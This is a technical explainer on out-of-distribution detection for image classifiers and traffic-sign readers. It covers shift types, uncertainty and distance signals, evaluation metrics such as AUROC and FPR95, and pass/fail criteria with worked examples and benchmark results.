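# Out-of-distribution detection signals and pass/fail criteria for testing AI systems

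## What an out-of-distribution test measures and decides

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test examines an AI system with inputs that differ in kind from the ones its developers built it for. Some tests measure how well the system still does its job. Others measure whether a detector, a monitoring component that runs alongside the system, flags these inputs. Statisticians have searched data for anomalies and outliers for many decades, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces the first OOD detection methods for deep neural networks only to 2016.

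Traffic-sign readers are a convenient example because they are now common. Awan reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (2026) that new cars sold in the European Union have had to carry intelligent speed assistance since July 2024. The system works out the current speed limit from a camera, map data or both, and displays it to the driver.

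### Why good scores on familiar data can mislead

Developers usually score a model on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that these examples are almost always drawn at random from the same pool as the training examples. A high score therefore shows that the model can handle new examples of a familiar kind, but not that it can handle fog, foreign signs or a scratched lens if the pool contained none.

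*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), gives the example of a model that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. Inside that range the model follows the curve well, because it only has to fill in between points it has seen (interpolation). Outside the range it has to guess (extrapolation), and its predictions drift away from the curve. Valdenegro-Toro calls failure there "almost guaranteed". In Lohn's experiments, however, performance fell gradually as inputs moved away from the training data, at a rate sometimes comparable to that of people. A gradual decline is harder for testers to deal with, because it leaves no natural point at which inputs start to count as out-of-distribution.

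Classifiers are also limited by what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed-set assumption, that the categories in the training data are the only ones in the world. A model trained to label pictures as cats or dogs will label an aeroplane as one or the other. Li and colleagues argue that it may even do so with high confidence if the aeroplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs. The model's training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both.

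### Out of which distribution?

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to reference data, the data set that represents normal conditions in a test. This is often the training set. For example, a Chinese road sign is OOD for a model trained on European signs but ordinary for one trained on signs in Shanghai.

Engineers also use a written reference called the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) in effect contains one for speed assistance. Its performance requirements apply to signs that follow national standards for design and position, have no significant damage and are not covered by leaves, snow or dirt. The car must have a clear view of the sign for at least one second. The requirements apply both day and night, but not in direct blinding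 sunlight or in fog, heavy rain or snow that affects visibility. A snow-covered sign in Finland is therefore outside the required conditions, no matter how often drivers there see one.

A model's actual knowledge can differ from its written domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector. If the car was built for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the design domain and a rare European sign lies inside it. But the model may never have learned the rare sign if it saw only a few training images of it. The model can also have gaps within the region it otherwise covers, for instance when developers choose the training settings with the best overall score and those settings happen to give poor results on one particular sign.

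The rare European sign is a normal input within the design domain, so the manufacturer owes the driver a correct reading. But it is OOD relative to what the model learned, so an alarm would be appropriate. Two laboratories could classify the same photograph differently and both be right by their own reference. Researchers also disagree about how broadly to define OOD. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some reserve the term for entirely new classes, while others include changes of style or context in classes the model already knows.

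### Four ways in which data change

X is the input, here a camera image, and Y is the correct label, here the meaning of the sign. *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation of the DataEval software library, gives the standard definitions of three kinds of change in terms of the probabilities of X and Y.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs from the training data, but the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a speed-sign reader trained on clear daytime images might be given foggy ones. A 50 sign still means 50, but the model had few training examples similar to the foggy image.

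Under label shift, the distribution of labels, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X | Y), stays the same. Suppose the training images came from town centres, where most signs show a speed limit of 30, but the car drives mostly on motorways. Each type of sign looks the same as it did in training, but a model adjusted to the old mix will report 30 too often when an image is unclear.

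Under concept shift, P(X) stays the same but P(Y | X) changes, so the same image has a different correct answer. For example, a town-boundary sign in many countries implies a speed limit without showing a number. If a government lowers that limit, the old reading of the sign becomes wrong. Inspecting the images cannot reveal a pure concept shift because the images have not changed, so the tester needs new labels.

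New classes are a separate case because they add to the set of possible labels. A sign reader that has no category for a newly introduced sign cannot label it correctly, so the best it can do is withhold an answer.

Papers classify new classes under different types of distribution shift. Valdenegro-Toro mentions them under feature shift, another name for covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues use a new class to illustrate label shift, and Li and colleagues call the appearance of unseen classes semantic shift. Anyone comparing two test reports therefore has to check how each defines these terms before comparing their results.

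The causes of shift are often mundane. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts, and a software module that supplies Celsius to a system built for Fahrenheit. Rain can be heavier than the designers planned for. Some scenes are too dangerous or expensive to collect, so the training data contain too few of them. Owners also take products to new places, for example by importing a car designed for American roads into Britain. A change of job can also cause shift, because a delivery robot meets a different mix of situations from a cleaning robot in the same hospital.

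Many of these causes arise simply because time passes. The European Commission requires manufacturers to keep the speed-limit function reliable for at least 14 years after a car leaves the factory, and to send updates when the official catalogue of signs changes.

### Performance and detection are separate questions

A test can examine the system's performance on OOD inputs. The natural result to report is the performance drop, which is performance on the reference data minus performance on the OOD data. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows how to set up such a test. On its overall benchmark, five conventional networks classify between about 92% and 94% of signs correctly. The study then runs ten further evaluations to measure performance on unfamiliar roads. For each regional target, it removes from training both the target data set and every image of that region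 in the other data sets, and then tests on the target. If the other data sets kept their images of the region, a model tested on a German data set might already have learned German signs from them.

A test can instead examine the detector by checking whether it flags OOD inputs and leaves normal ones unflagged. This test does not measure how well the system reads the signs.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tests one sign reader with 41 categories on both questions. Its OOD scenario includes known signs in unusual physical forms, which the system should read correctly, and signs from no known category, which it should refuse to classify. In one frame, the system labels an unfamiliar directional board "unknown" with 91% confidence. In another, it assigns an OOD sign to the category "direction" with 50% confidence. These selected frames illustrate the distinction, but they don't show how often the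 system gets either task right.

Success on one question implies little about the other. Suppose a reader scores 94% in clear weather and 93% in light mist. A detector that flags every misty image would detect mist perfectly, but it would keep interrupting a system that works. Hodge and colleagues point out that an OOD input isn't necessarily unsafe. They borrow the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings are new to it but don't affect whether it hits a wall.

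Lohn objects that OOD detection gives little information about how the system will behave outside familiar conditions. An alarm is most useful where a safe fallback exists, such as a driver who can take over. More automated vehicles have that option less often, so their performance in unfamiliar conditions matters more.

### Three families of signal

Every detector starts from a signal, a number that should rise when inputs are OOD.

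Uncertainty signals are computed from the model's own output. A sign reader typically assigns a probability to each category. If it puts nearly all the probability on "50", the signal is low; if it divides the probability among "30", "50" and "80", the signal is high. DataEval counts it as an advantage that these signals are unaffected by changes that leave the model's answers the same, such as a harmless change of lighting. The corresponding weakness is that the signal stays low when the model confidently misreads an unfamiliar sign. The signal can also be high for an ordinary input that is ambiguous. Li and colleagues conclude that these signals concern which known label fits an input, which is a different question from whether the input belongs to the reference distribution.

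Novelty signals measure how far an input lies from the reference data. The comparison usually uses features, the list of numbers a network computes from an image, so the signal can rise even when the model's confidence in its answer is high. The signal can also miss a new kind of input if its features resemble those of the reference data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance signal to detect dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily, so the signal did barely better than chance.

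Shift signals compare a whole batch or stream of inputs with the reference data. They can catch slow changes that checks on single images can miss. For example, ten thousand slightly dim images suggest that the camera is ageing, though any one of them would be unremarkable. DataEval explains that batch checks can miss a handful of real anomalies when the batch looks normal as a whole, and recommends running batch checks and single-input checks together.

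### From signal to alarm, and from result to verdict

A detector consists of a signal and an alarm threshold, which is the signal value above which the detector flags an input or a stream. The designers decide what happens after an alarm. The car might hand control to the driver, slow down or blank the display. Under the European Commission's rules, a car must show the driver a dedicated visual signal when, in certain listed circumstances, it has no speed limit available. If it displays an assumed limit anyway, it must show a question mark next to the number.

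Testing adds a second comparison. The tester runs the detector on inputs known to be normal or OOD, computes a result, and compares it with an acceptance limit, the value needed to pass. Lowering this limit makes the test easier to pass without changing the detector, whereas lowering the alarm threshold makes the detector flag more inputs, both normal and OOD.

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags. Suppose three normal signs produce signals of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD signs produce 0.5 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector flags both OOD signs and one normal sign, so the detection rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is 33%. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags only the sign at 0.9, so the detection rate falls to 50% and the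 false alarm rate falls to 0%.

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare signals without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher signal than a random in-distribution one. The five signs above form six pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution sign. The OOD sign has the higher signal in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance performance gives 0.5, and the distance signal that failed on dogs scored 0.537.

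FPR95 is the error rate on one class at the threshold that classifies 95% of the other class correctly; papers differ on which class is held at 95%. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists both AUROC and FPR95 among the field's standardised measures. Neither measure alone determines whether a system passes. A high AUROC means that some threshold might work well, but the product may use a different one.

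Performance tests need an acceptance limit but no alarm threshold. To pass the European Commission's road test, a car must determine the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types. The standard route is 400 km long, with each road type making up at least a quarter of it and at least 15% of the distance in darkness. These rules are clear enough for another laboratory to apply, but a pass gives no assurance about performance in fog because the requirement covers only the conditions described earlier.

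The choice of measure can matter as much as the pass threshold. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars on ordinary roads and scored how often they displayed the correct speed limit, both by distance and by changes of limit. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that the worst car, an MG ZS, was correct over 91.3% of the distance, just above the European threshold. It was correct for only 74.3% of the changes. The best car, a BMW i5, scored 98.39% by distance and 90.3% by changes. Scoring by distance gives more weight to one sign read correctly on a long motorway stretch than to one missed at the edge of a village. Three cars are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a "90% correct" criterion is incomplete unless it specifies what the percentage is measured over.

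All three cars also displayed speed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 15 and 100 mph. Awan quotes a Thatcham engineer who proposes filtering out readings outside each market's recognised limits, which requires no statistical signal.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a sign reader receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. The detector flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. The driver gets 590 alarms, of which only 95, about 16%, are real.

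In general, if p is the share of inputs that are OOD, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is pD / (pD + (1 − p)F). The same detector produces very different experiences as p changes:

| Share of 10,000 inputs that are OOD | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
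| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | about 2% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of normal and OOD images corresponds to the top row, but most cars on most days are nearer the bottom. AUROC and FPR95 are identical in all four rows because they don't depend on the proportions of the two classes. For this reason, *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends measures based on precision, the share of alarms that are real, when OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector above would need a false alarm rate just under 1% for half its alarms to be real.

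The more images a system processes per second, the lower its error rate per image must be. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even aviation's target of one failure in a thousand hours. At that speed, a 5% false alarm rate means 1,800 falsely flagged images an hour. Because consecutive images resemble each other, the errors will come in bursts, and the driver will notice fewer separate alarms than that, but still far too many.

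Hodge and colleagues advise developers to write detector requirements as measurable rates, such as a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector". They add that in safety-critical work, missing few OOD inputs matters more than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms will slow the system down and reduce the operator's trust in it. Judging by the table, the requirement should also state how common OOD inputs are likely to be, because the two rates alone don't determine what share of the alarms will be correct.

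## Image classifiers tested on their own uncertainty

The detector that needs the least computation for an image classifier uses only numbers the classifier already produces. Researchers often test such detectors on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs whose standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. The classifier is often ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. For each photograph, it outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each of the 1,000 categories. The category with the largest logit becomes the label, and the detector gets its uncertainty signal from the pattern of all the logits.

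### From logits to a signal

Let z_k be the logit of category k. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest signal is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest p_k. Detectors use 1 − max p_k so that the signal rises as the classifier's confidence falls.

Predictive entropy takes every category into account:

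H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities is zero when one category has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, ln K for K categories, when all categories are equally probable.

The energy signal skips the softmax step and works directly from the logits:

E = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

Some versions of the energy score divide the logits by a constant called the temperature, which equals 1 here. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) describes the score as essentially a smooth version of the largest logit. The minus sign makes the score higher when the logits are low.

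Suppose a classifier has only three categories: husky, malamute and tabby cat. It outputs the logits (5, 1, 0) for an X-ray of a hand, which belongs to none of these categories. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 152.1, so the probabilities are 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. The classifier then outputs (2.0, 1.9, 0.1) for an ordinary photograph of a husky from behind. These exponentials are 7.39, 6.69 and 1.11, which add up to 15.18, so the probabilities are 0.487, 0.440 and 0.073.

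| Signal (higher should mean OOD) | X-ray, logits (5, 1, 0) | Husky, logits (2.0, 1.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − maximum softmax probability | 0.024 | 0.513 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.129 | 0.902 |
| Energy | −5.02 | −2.72 |

All three signals are higher for the husky, so any alarm threshold low enough to flag the X-ray will flag the husky too. In a test with only these two images, each signal would have an AUROC of 0. The formulas are working correctly, since the husky really is hard to tell from a malamute and the classifier does give the X-ray one clear label. This is why Li and colleagues object to using this kind of uncertainty as a sign of novelty.

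Energy can rank images differently from MSP and entropy. Adding 4 to each of the husky's logits gives (6.0, 5.9, 4.1). The softmax function cancels any constant added to every logit, so the probabilities, MSP and entropy stay the same. The energy falls to −6.72, below the X-ray's −5.02, and now ranks the two images correctly. Energy therefore has an advantage if familiar images tend to produce higher logits for every class, which has to be tested by experiment.

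### Noisy data and missing data

A classifier can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data. For example, a photo of a husky from behind may not show the features that distinguish it from a malamute, and further training would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. OOD detection aims to measure epistemic uncertainty, since an input from an unseen distribution is the standard example of something the model lacks knowledge about.

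MSP, entropy and energy from a single network don't separate the two causes of uncertainty. For example, a probability of 0.5 for each of two categories could come from either cause. Methods meant to separate the causes need several predictions for the same image.

Monte Carlo dropout gets these from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations inside the network to zero. Normally developers switch it off after training. Here they leave it on and run the image through the network M times, so each pass gives slightly different probabilities. If p_mk is the probability of category k in pass m, and p̄_k is the average over all passes, the variance signal is:

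V = Σ_k (1/M) Σ_m (p_mk − p̄_k)²

A deep ensemble instead trains M separate copies of the network, usually from different random starting points. Its disagreement signal is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

Researchers also call this quantity mutual information. The first term represents total uncertainty and the second the aleatoric part, so their difference should be the epistemic part. Either formula works with either source of predictions.

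Two images can look equally suspicious by total entropy alone even when the networks disagree about only one of them. Take an example with two networks and two categories. If both networks give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for the first image, the total entropy and the average of the individual entropies are both 0.693, so the disagreement is zero. If one network gives 0.9 and 0.1 for the second image and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average prediction is still 0.5 and 0.5, so the total entropy is still 0.693. But the average of the individual entropies is only 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.368, and the variance signal rises from 0 to 0.32.

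*Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) treats high disagreement as a sign that the model has seen too little similar training data, and that the input is therefore likely OOD. The second inference is weaker than the first, because networks can also disagree about a rare category that belongs to the reference data. An OOD input can also produce almost no disagreement, as when every network in the ensemble labels the X-ray a husky with high confidence. The networks all learned from the same photographs, so their mistakes may not differ.

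There is also evidence that the separation is incomplete in practice. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) examined models that label each region of an image. In nearly all of them, the epistemic part was much smaller than the aleatoric part, a problem the study calls epistemic collapse. The total then gives little information beyond the aleatoric part. Ensembles showed less collapse and were also the best at OOD detection. The size of the effect may not carry over to models that label whole photographs.

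### The OpenOOD protocol

Until recently, researchers mostly chose their own test data for OOD detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the set-ups of more than 100 papers and found little consistency. Some earlier methods had been tuned on the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 standardised the data sets, splits and measures, and papers published in 2026 still use it.

Its main ImageNet benchmark takes its 1,000 known categories from the ImageNet training set. The in-distribution test set has 45,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, and the other 5,000 are for tuning. Near-OOD images come from two datasets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet, which its makers chose because they are easy to confuse with the known ones. NINCO has 5,879 images, each of which its curators inspected to make sure it contained no object from the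 1,000 categories. They had found such objects in earlier OOD test sets. Far-OOD images come from iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), Textures (surfaces and patterns) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). Another 1,763 images from OpenImage-O serve as OOD examples for tuning.

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the data sets into "near" and "far" by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The names suggest grouping by image similarity, but they judged ImageNet's 1,000 categories too diverse for that. Lower scores on near-OOD data are therefore partly built into the benchmark.

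OpenOOD reports AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, and FPR95. It treats OOD as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat ordinary images as the positive class. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the signal's direction is also reversed, but it can change FPR95.

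With ResNet-50, MSP had an AUROC of 0.760 on near-OOD and 0.852 on far-OOD images. Energy, which is computed from the logits, scored 0.759 and 0.895, a gain of about four points on only the easier, far-OOD images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* gives the FPR95 of MSP on the same benchmark as 65.7% for near-OOD and 51.5% for far-OOD images. A detector using MSP would therefore have to flag about two thirds of ordinary images to catch 95% of the near-OOD ones. Generalised entropy, a relative of predictive entropy, lowered the far-OOD figure to 35.6% but the near-OOD figure only to 65.3%.

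SSB-hard accounts for much of the difficulty. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that MSP with ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.721 and an FPR95 of 74.5% on it. DenseNet-121 did about as badly, with an AUROC of 0.711 and an FPR95 of 75.5%.

More accurate classifiers don't necessarily give better signals. In OpenOOD's tests, ResNet-50 labelled 76.2% of ordinary images correctly, while two transformer networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, reached 81.1% and 81.6%. But *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* lists a near-OOD AUROC for MSP of 0.735 with ViT-B/16, below ResNet-50's result, and 0.768 with Swin-T, slightly above it.

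OpenOOD ranks detectors but sets no acceptance limit, so none of these results is a pass or a fail. FPR95 uses an alarm threshold that depends on the OOD test images, which the operator of a real system won't have in advance. To get a usable threshold, a developer could find the signal value that only 5% of the 5,000 in-distribution tuning images exceed, then measure how many OOD images exceed it. This would give a detection rate at a known false alarm rate, to which the developer could apply an acceptance limit.

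A second laboratory would also need to know which OOD images the developers had used for tuning. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this matters with 11 ImageNet models. Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's designated tuning images did not inflate the results. Fitting a linear rule to the network's features did, because the rule partly learned to recognise the particular OOD data set used to fit it. The rule's AUROC was 0.989 when they included half of the test OOD data set in the fitting, and 0.917 when they withheld that data set entirely.

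### What several predictions add

Hofman, Damke and colleagues compared the signals directly in *probly* (November 2026), a paper that introduces a software library of the same name. They tested 23 uncertainty methods under a version of the OpenOOD protocol. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 further and averaged the results of three runs. The near-OOD data sets were SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD data sets were iNaturalist and Textures. The variance rows below are averages of the study's results for the individual data sets.

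| Method | Predictions per image | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 1 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, disagreement | 100 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, variance | 100 | 0.723 | 0.745 |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 10 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Deep ensemble, variance | 10 | 0.746 | 0.791 |
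| Credal wrapper | 10 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

Running an image through the network 100 times with dropout did no better than running it once. The ensemble of ten networks gained four points on far-OOD images but less than one point on near-OOD images, and took about 25 hours to train instead of three. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant fitted on ordinary images, did slightly better than the ensemble on near-OOD images and required almost no extra computation. The ensemble may have been at a disadvantage because its networks all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. Networks trained from scratch would probably disagree more.

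The formula mattered more than the number of predictions. Replacing disagreement with variance lowered the dropout method's AUROC by 5 points on near-OOD images, with the same networks and images. A third formula, based only on each network's top category, did worse still, because it equals zero whenever all the networks agree on the label. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble, but it takes the lowest and highest probability they give each category and measures how far entropy could vary within those ranges. This change alone raised AUROC by 1.7 points on near-OOD images. Hofman and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should state the measure as explicitly as the method. Another laboratory could not repeat a test knowing only that it used a deep ensemble.

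Evidential methods train a network to output its epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. They are the methods most strongly claimed to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but they were among the worst performers. The posterior network, for example, scored 0.547 on near-OOD images and 0.564 on far-OOD images, not much better than chance.

The results on individual data sets also cast doubt on the near and far labels. The ensemble's disagreement signal had an AUROC of 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO, both labeled near-OOD, and 0.825 on Textures and 0.815 on iNaturalist, both labeled far-OOD. The near-OOD average of 0.783 therefore combines the hardest and easiest of the four data sets.

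These figures don't match the earlier ones either. The single network's 0.779 on far-OOD images is well below the 0.852 that Zhang and colleagues reported for MSP with ResNet-50, but Hofman and colleagues had trained the model further and left out OpenImage-O. Rankings can also change between such set-ups. If a buyer had required a near-OOD AUROC of at least 0.80, the ensemble would have failed. The credal wrapper scored 0.800 with a spread of 0.001 between runs, so it would have passed or failed depending on the run.

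### Ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong

The husky example suggests that uncertainty signals will not distinguish hard ordinary images from OOD ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested this on a large scale. They were mainly interested in wrong labels in the training data (label noise), which are common when companies collect labels from websites or pay crowds of workers for them.

The researchers used two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a set of clothing photographs from shopping sites. They prepared 22 sets of training labels for these images: 4 clean, 6 with real human or web errors, and 12 with artificial errors at matching rates. Between 9% and 40% of the labels in each noisy set were wrong. They trained three types of network three times on each set and saved each network at two stages of training, which produced 396 classifiers. They then applied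 20 detectors from OpenOOD, including MSP, energy and generalised entropy, to each classifier and tested them on seven OOD data sets. All the test labels were clean.

Even when only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all the models fell by more than 5 points. MSP's best result on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.913 with clean labels to 0.825 with the noisiest human labels, and its best result on the clothing photographs fell from 0.776 to 0.660.

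To find the reason, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues split the ordinary test images by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and compared each group with the OOD images. For the wrongly labelled images, MSP had a median AUROC of about 0.5, so it was typically no better than chance at telling a misclassified ordinary image from an OOD one. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of 0.6 or more, and all four use the network's internal features. The other 16 had medians of 0.55 or less.

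The result hardly depended on how accurate the classifier was, so the noisy labels are probably not to blame. A clean training set reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to distinguish from OOD images. The study also tested a more realistic case, using ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on half of the categories in a bird or aircraft dataset. The other half served as OOD images. All 20 detectors again separated mistakes from OOD images poorly, although the label errors in this case were artificial.

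The finding explains why accurate classifiers often appear to have good OOD detectors. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct images) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified images)

Suppose the signal has an AUROC of 0.95 when separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones, and 0.5 when separating them from misclassified ones. If the classifier's accuracy is 95%, the overall AUROC is 0.93. At 76%, about the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it is 0.84, and at 60% it is 0.77. A developer could therefore raise the benchmark score by improving the classifier, without making the detector any better at telling mistakes from unfamiliar images. A benchmark with an easy in-distribution task can hide this problem almost completely, because the classifier makes few mistakes on it.

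### When a system should flag both

One could argue that this confusion is harmless, because a misclassified image should also raise an alarm. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues themselves ask whether detectors should really avoid flagging such images. Hodge and colleagues say OOD detection should identify model uncertainty and unsafe outputs as well as anomalous inputs.

The reply is convincing for some uses. A biologist who reviews every flagged photograph from a wildlife survey would want to see both the animals that the classifier doesn't know and the ones it has mislabelled. But if the survey uses the flags to look for species missing from its catalogue, badly lit photographs of common deer would waste the biologist's time.

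OpenOOD applies the stricter view in its full-spectrum detection test, which adds corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual pictures of the known categories to the in-distribution side, so flagging one counts as a false alarm. MSP's near-OOD AUROC falls from 0.760 to 0.608, and its far-OOD AUROC from 0.852 to 0.723. Zhang and colleagues regard such alarms as undesirable because a person would still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. However, the classifier labels only 54% of this enlarged set correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary images. Many of the alarms may therefore have been for pictures it mislabelled, which the test still counts as the detector's errors.

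The choice also affects which signal to use. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that MSP was better than ensemble disagreement at catching misclassified images but worse at catching OOD ones. The paper's explanation is that mistakes on ordinary images arise from both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, while disagreement is meant to isolate only the epistemic part. A team that wants alarms for any unreliable label could therefore reasonably choose MSP, even though it was worse at detecting OOD images.

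The same detector can pass or fail depending on whether it is supposed to flag ordinary photographs that the classifier mislabels. Suppose a test requires a detection rate of at least 90% and a false alarm rate of at most 10%. It uses 1,000 photographs: 720 ordinary ones that the classifier labels correctly, 180 ordinary ones that it mislabels, and 100 OOD ones. The detector flags 36 of the first group, 162 of the second and 90 of the third. If it should flag only OOD photographs, its detection rate is 90% but its false alarm rate is 22% (198 of 900), so it fails. If it should also flag mislabeled photographs, its detection rate is still 90% (252 of 280) but its false alarm rate is 5% (36 of 720), so it passes.

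| What the detector should flag | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images only | 90 of 100 (90%) | 198 of 900 (22%) | Fail |
| OOD and mislabelled images | 252 of 280 (90%) | 36 of 720 (5%) | Pass |

The second definition also has drawbacks. The tester needs a correct label for every ordinary image, and errors in those labels would count against the detector. The result applies to only one version of the classifier, because an update that corrects some of the 180 mistakes changes which images the detector should flag. The combined detection rate can also hide a failure on the rarer group. A detector that caught all 180 misclassified images but only 72 of the 100 OOD images would also reach 252 out of 280. Separate limits for the two groups would prevent this.

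Both definitions require an alarm for the X-ray, but its uncertainty signal is lower than that of many ordinary photographs, so no reasonable threshold on that signal will flag it.

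## Image classifiers tested on distance from their training data

A novelty signal could still flag the X-ray that the classifier confidently labels a husky if the image's features lie far from those of the reference data. Detectors compare features because distances between raw pixels can be misleading. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) gives the example of a dog with cat-like fur, which can be closer to a cat, pixel by pixel, than some cats are to each other. The features usually come from the layer just before the logits, which outputs 2,048 numbers per image in ResNet-50.

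### Two ways to measure distance

The Mahalanobis distance summarises each category by the average of its training features, μ_c. One covariance matrix, Σ, describes how features usually vary around those averages. If f(x) is the feature list of image x, the signal is the squared distance to the nearest average:

M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse of Σ makes a deviation count for less in directions where ordinary images vary a lot. For example, a network might have only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and a husky average of (10, 10). An image at (16, 10) is 6 units from the average, which is two standard deviations, so M is 4. An image at (10, 14) is closer, at 4 units, but that is four standard deviations, so M is 16 and the image is more suspicious.

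To compute the nearest-neighbour signal, the detector stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the k-th closest of them, without using averages.

Unlike the nearest-neighbour signal, Mahalanobis distance assumes that each category forms a single, roughly Gaussian cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. If one feature is near 2 for huskies seen from the front and near 18 for huskies seen from behind, the average is 10, where there are no huskies. On this feature, an unfamiliar image with a value of 10 gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis signal, but the nearest-neighbour signal would detect the gap because the nearest training image is about 8 units away.

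That flexibility requires more memory. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, a nearest-neighbour detector on ResNet-50 would store about 2.6 billion numbers, while the averages and covariance matrix need about 6 million. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* proposes a compromise that divides each category into clusters and stores only the lowest and highest value of each feature in each cluster. The signal is the number of features that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted category.

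None of these formulas helps when OOD images have the same features as ordinary ones, as with the dogs and cats described earlier.

### Density models and reconstruction error

A density model learns a probability density p(x) from the reference images and needs no category labels. The signal is −log p(x), on the assumption that OOD images have low density.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, reproduced a well-known failure of this assumption. They trained a flow model, which reversibly transforms images into random noise, on CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of street photographs of house numbers. The density signal had an AUROC of 0.105, so SVHN images usually had a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. When they swapped the data sets, the AUROC was 0.980. Density mostly tracked how simple an image was, so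 the simple images of house numbers had high densities.

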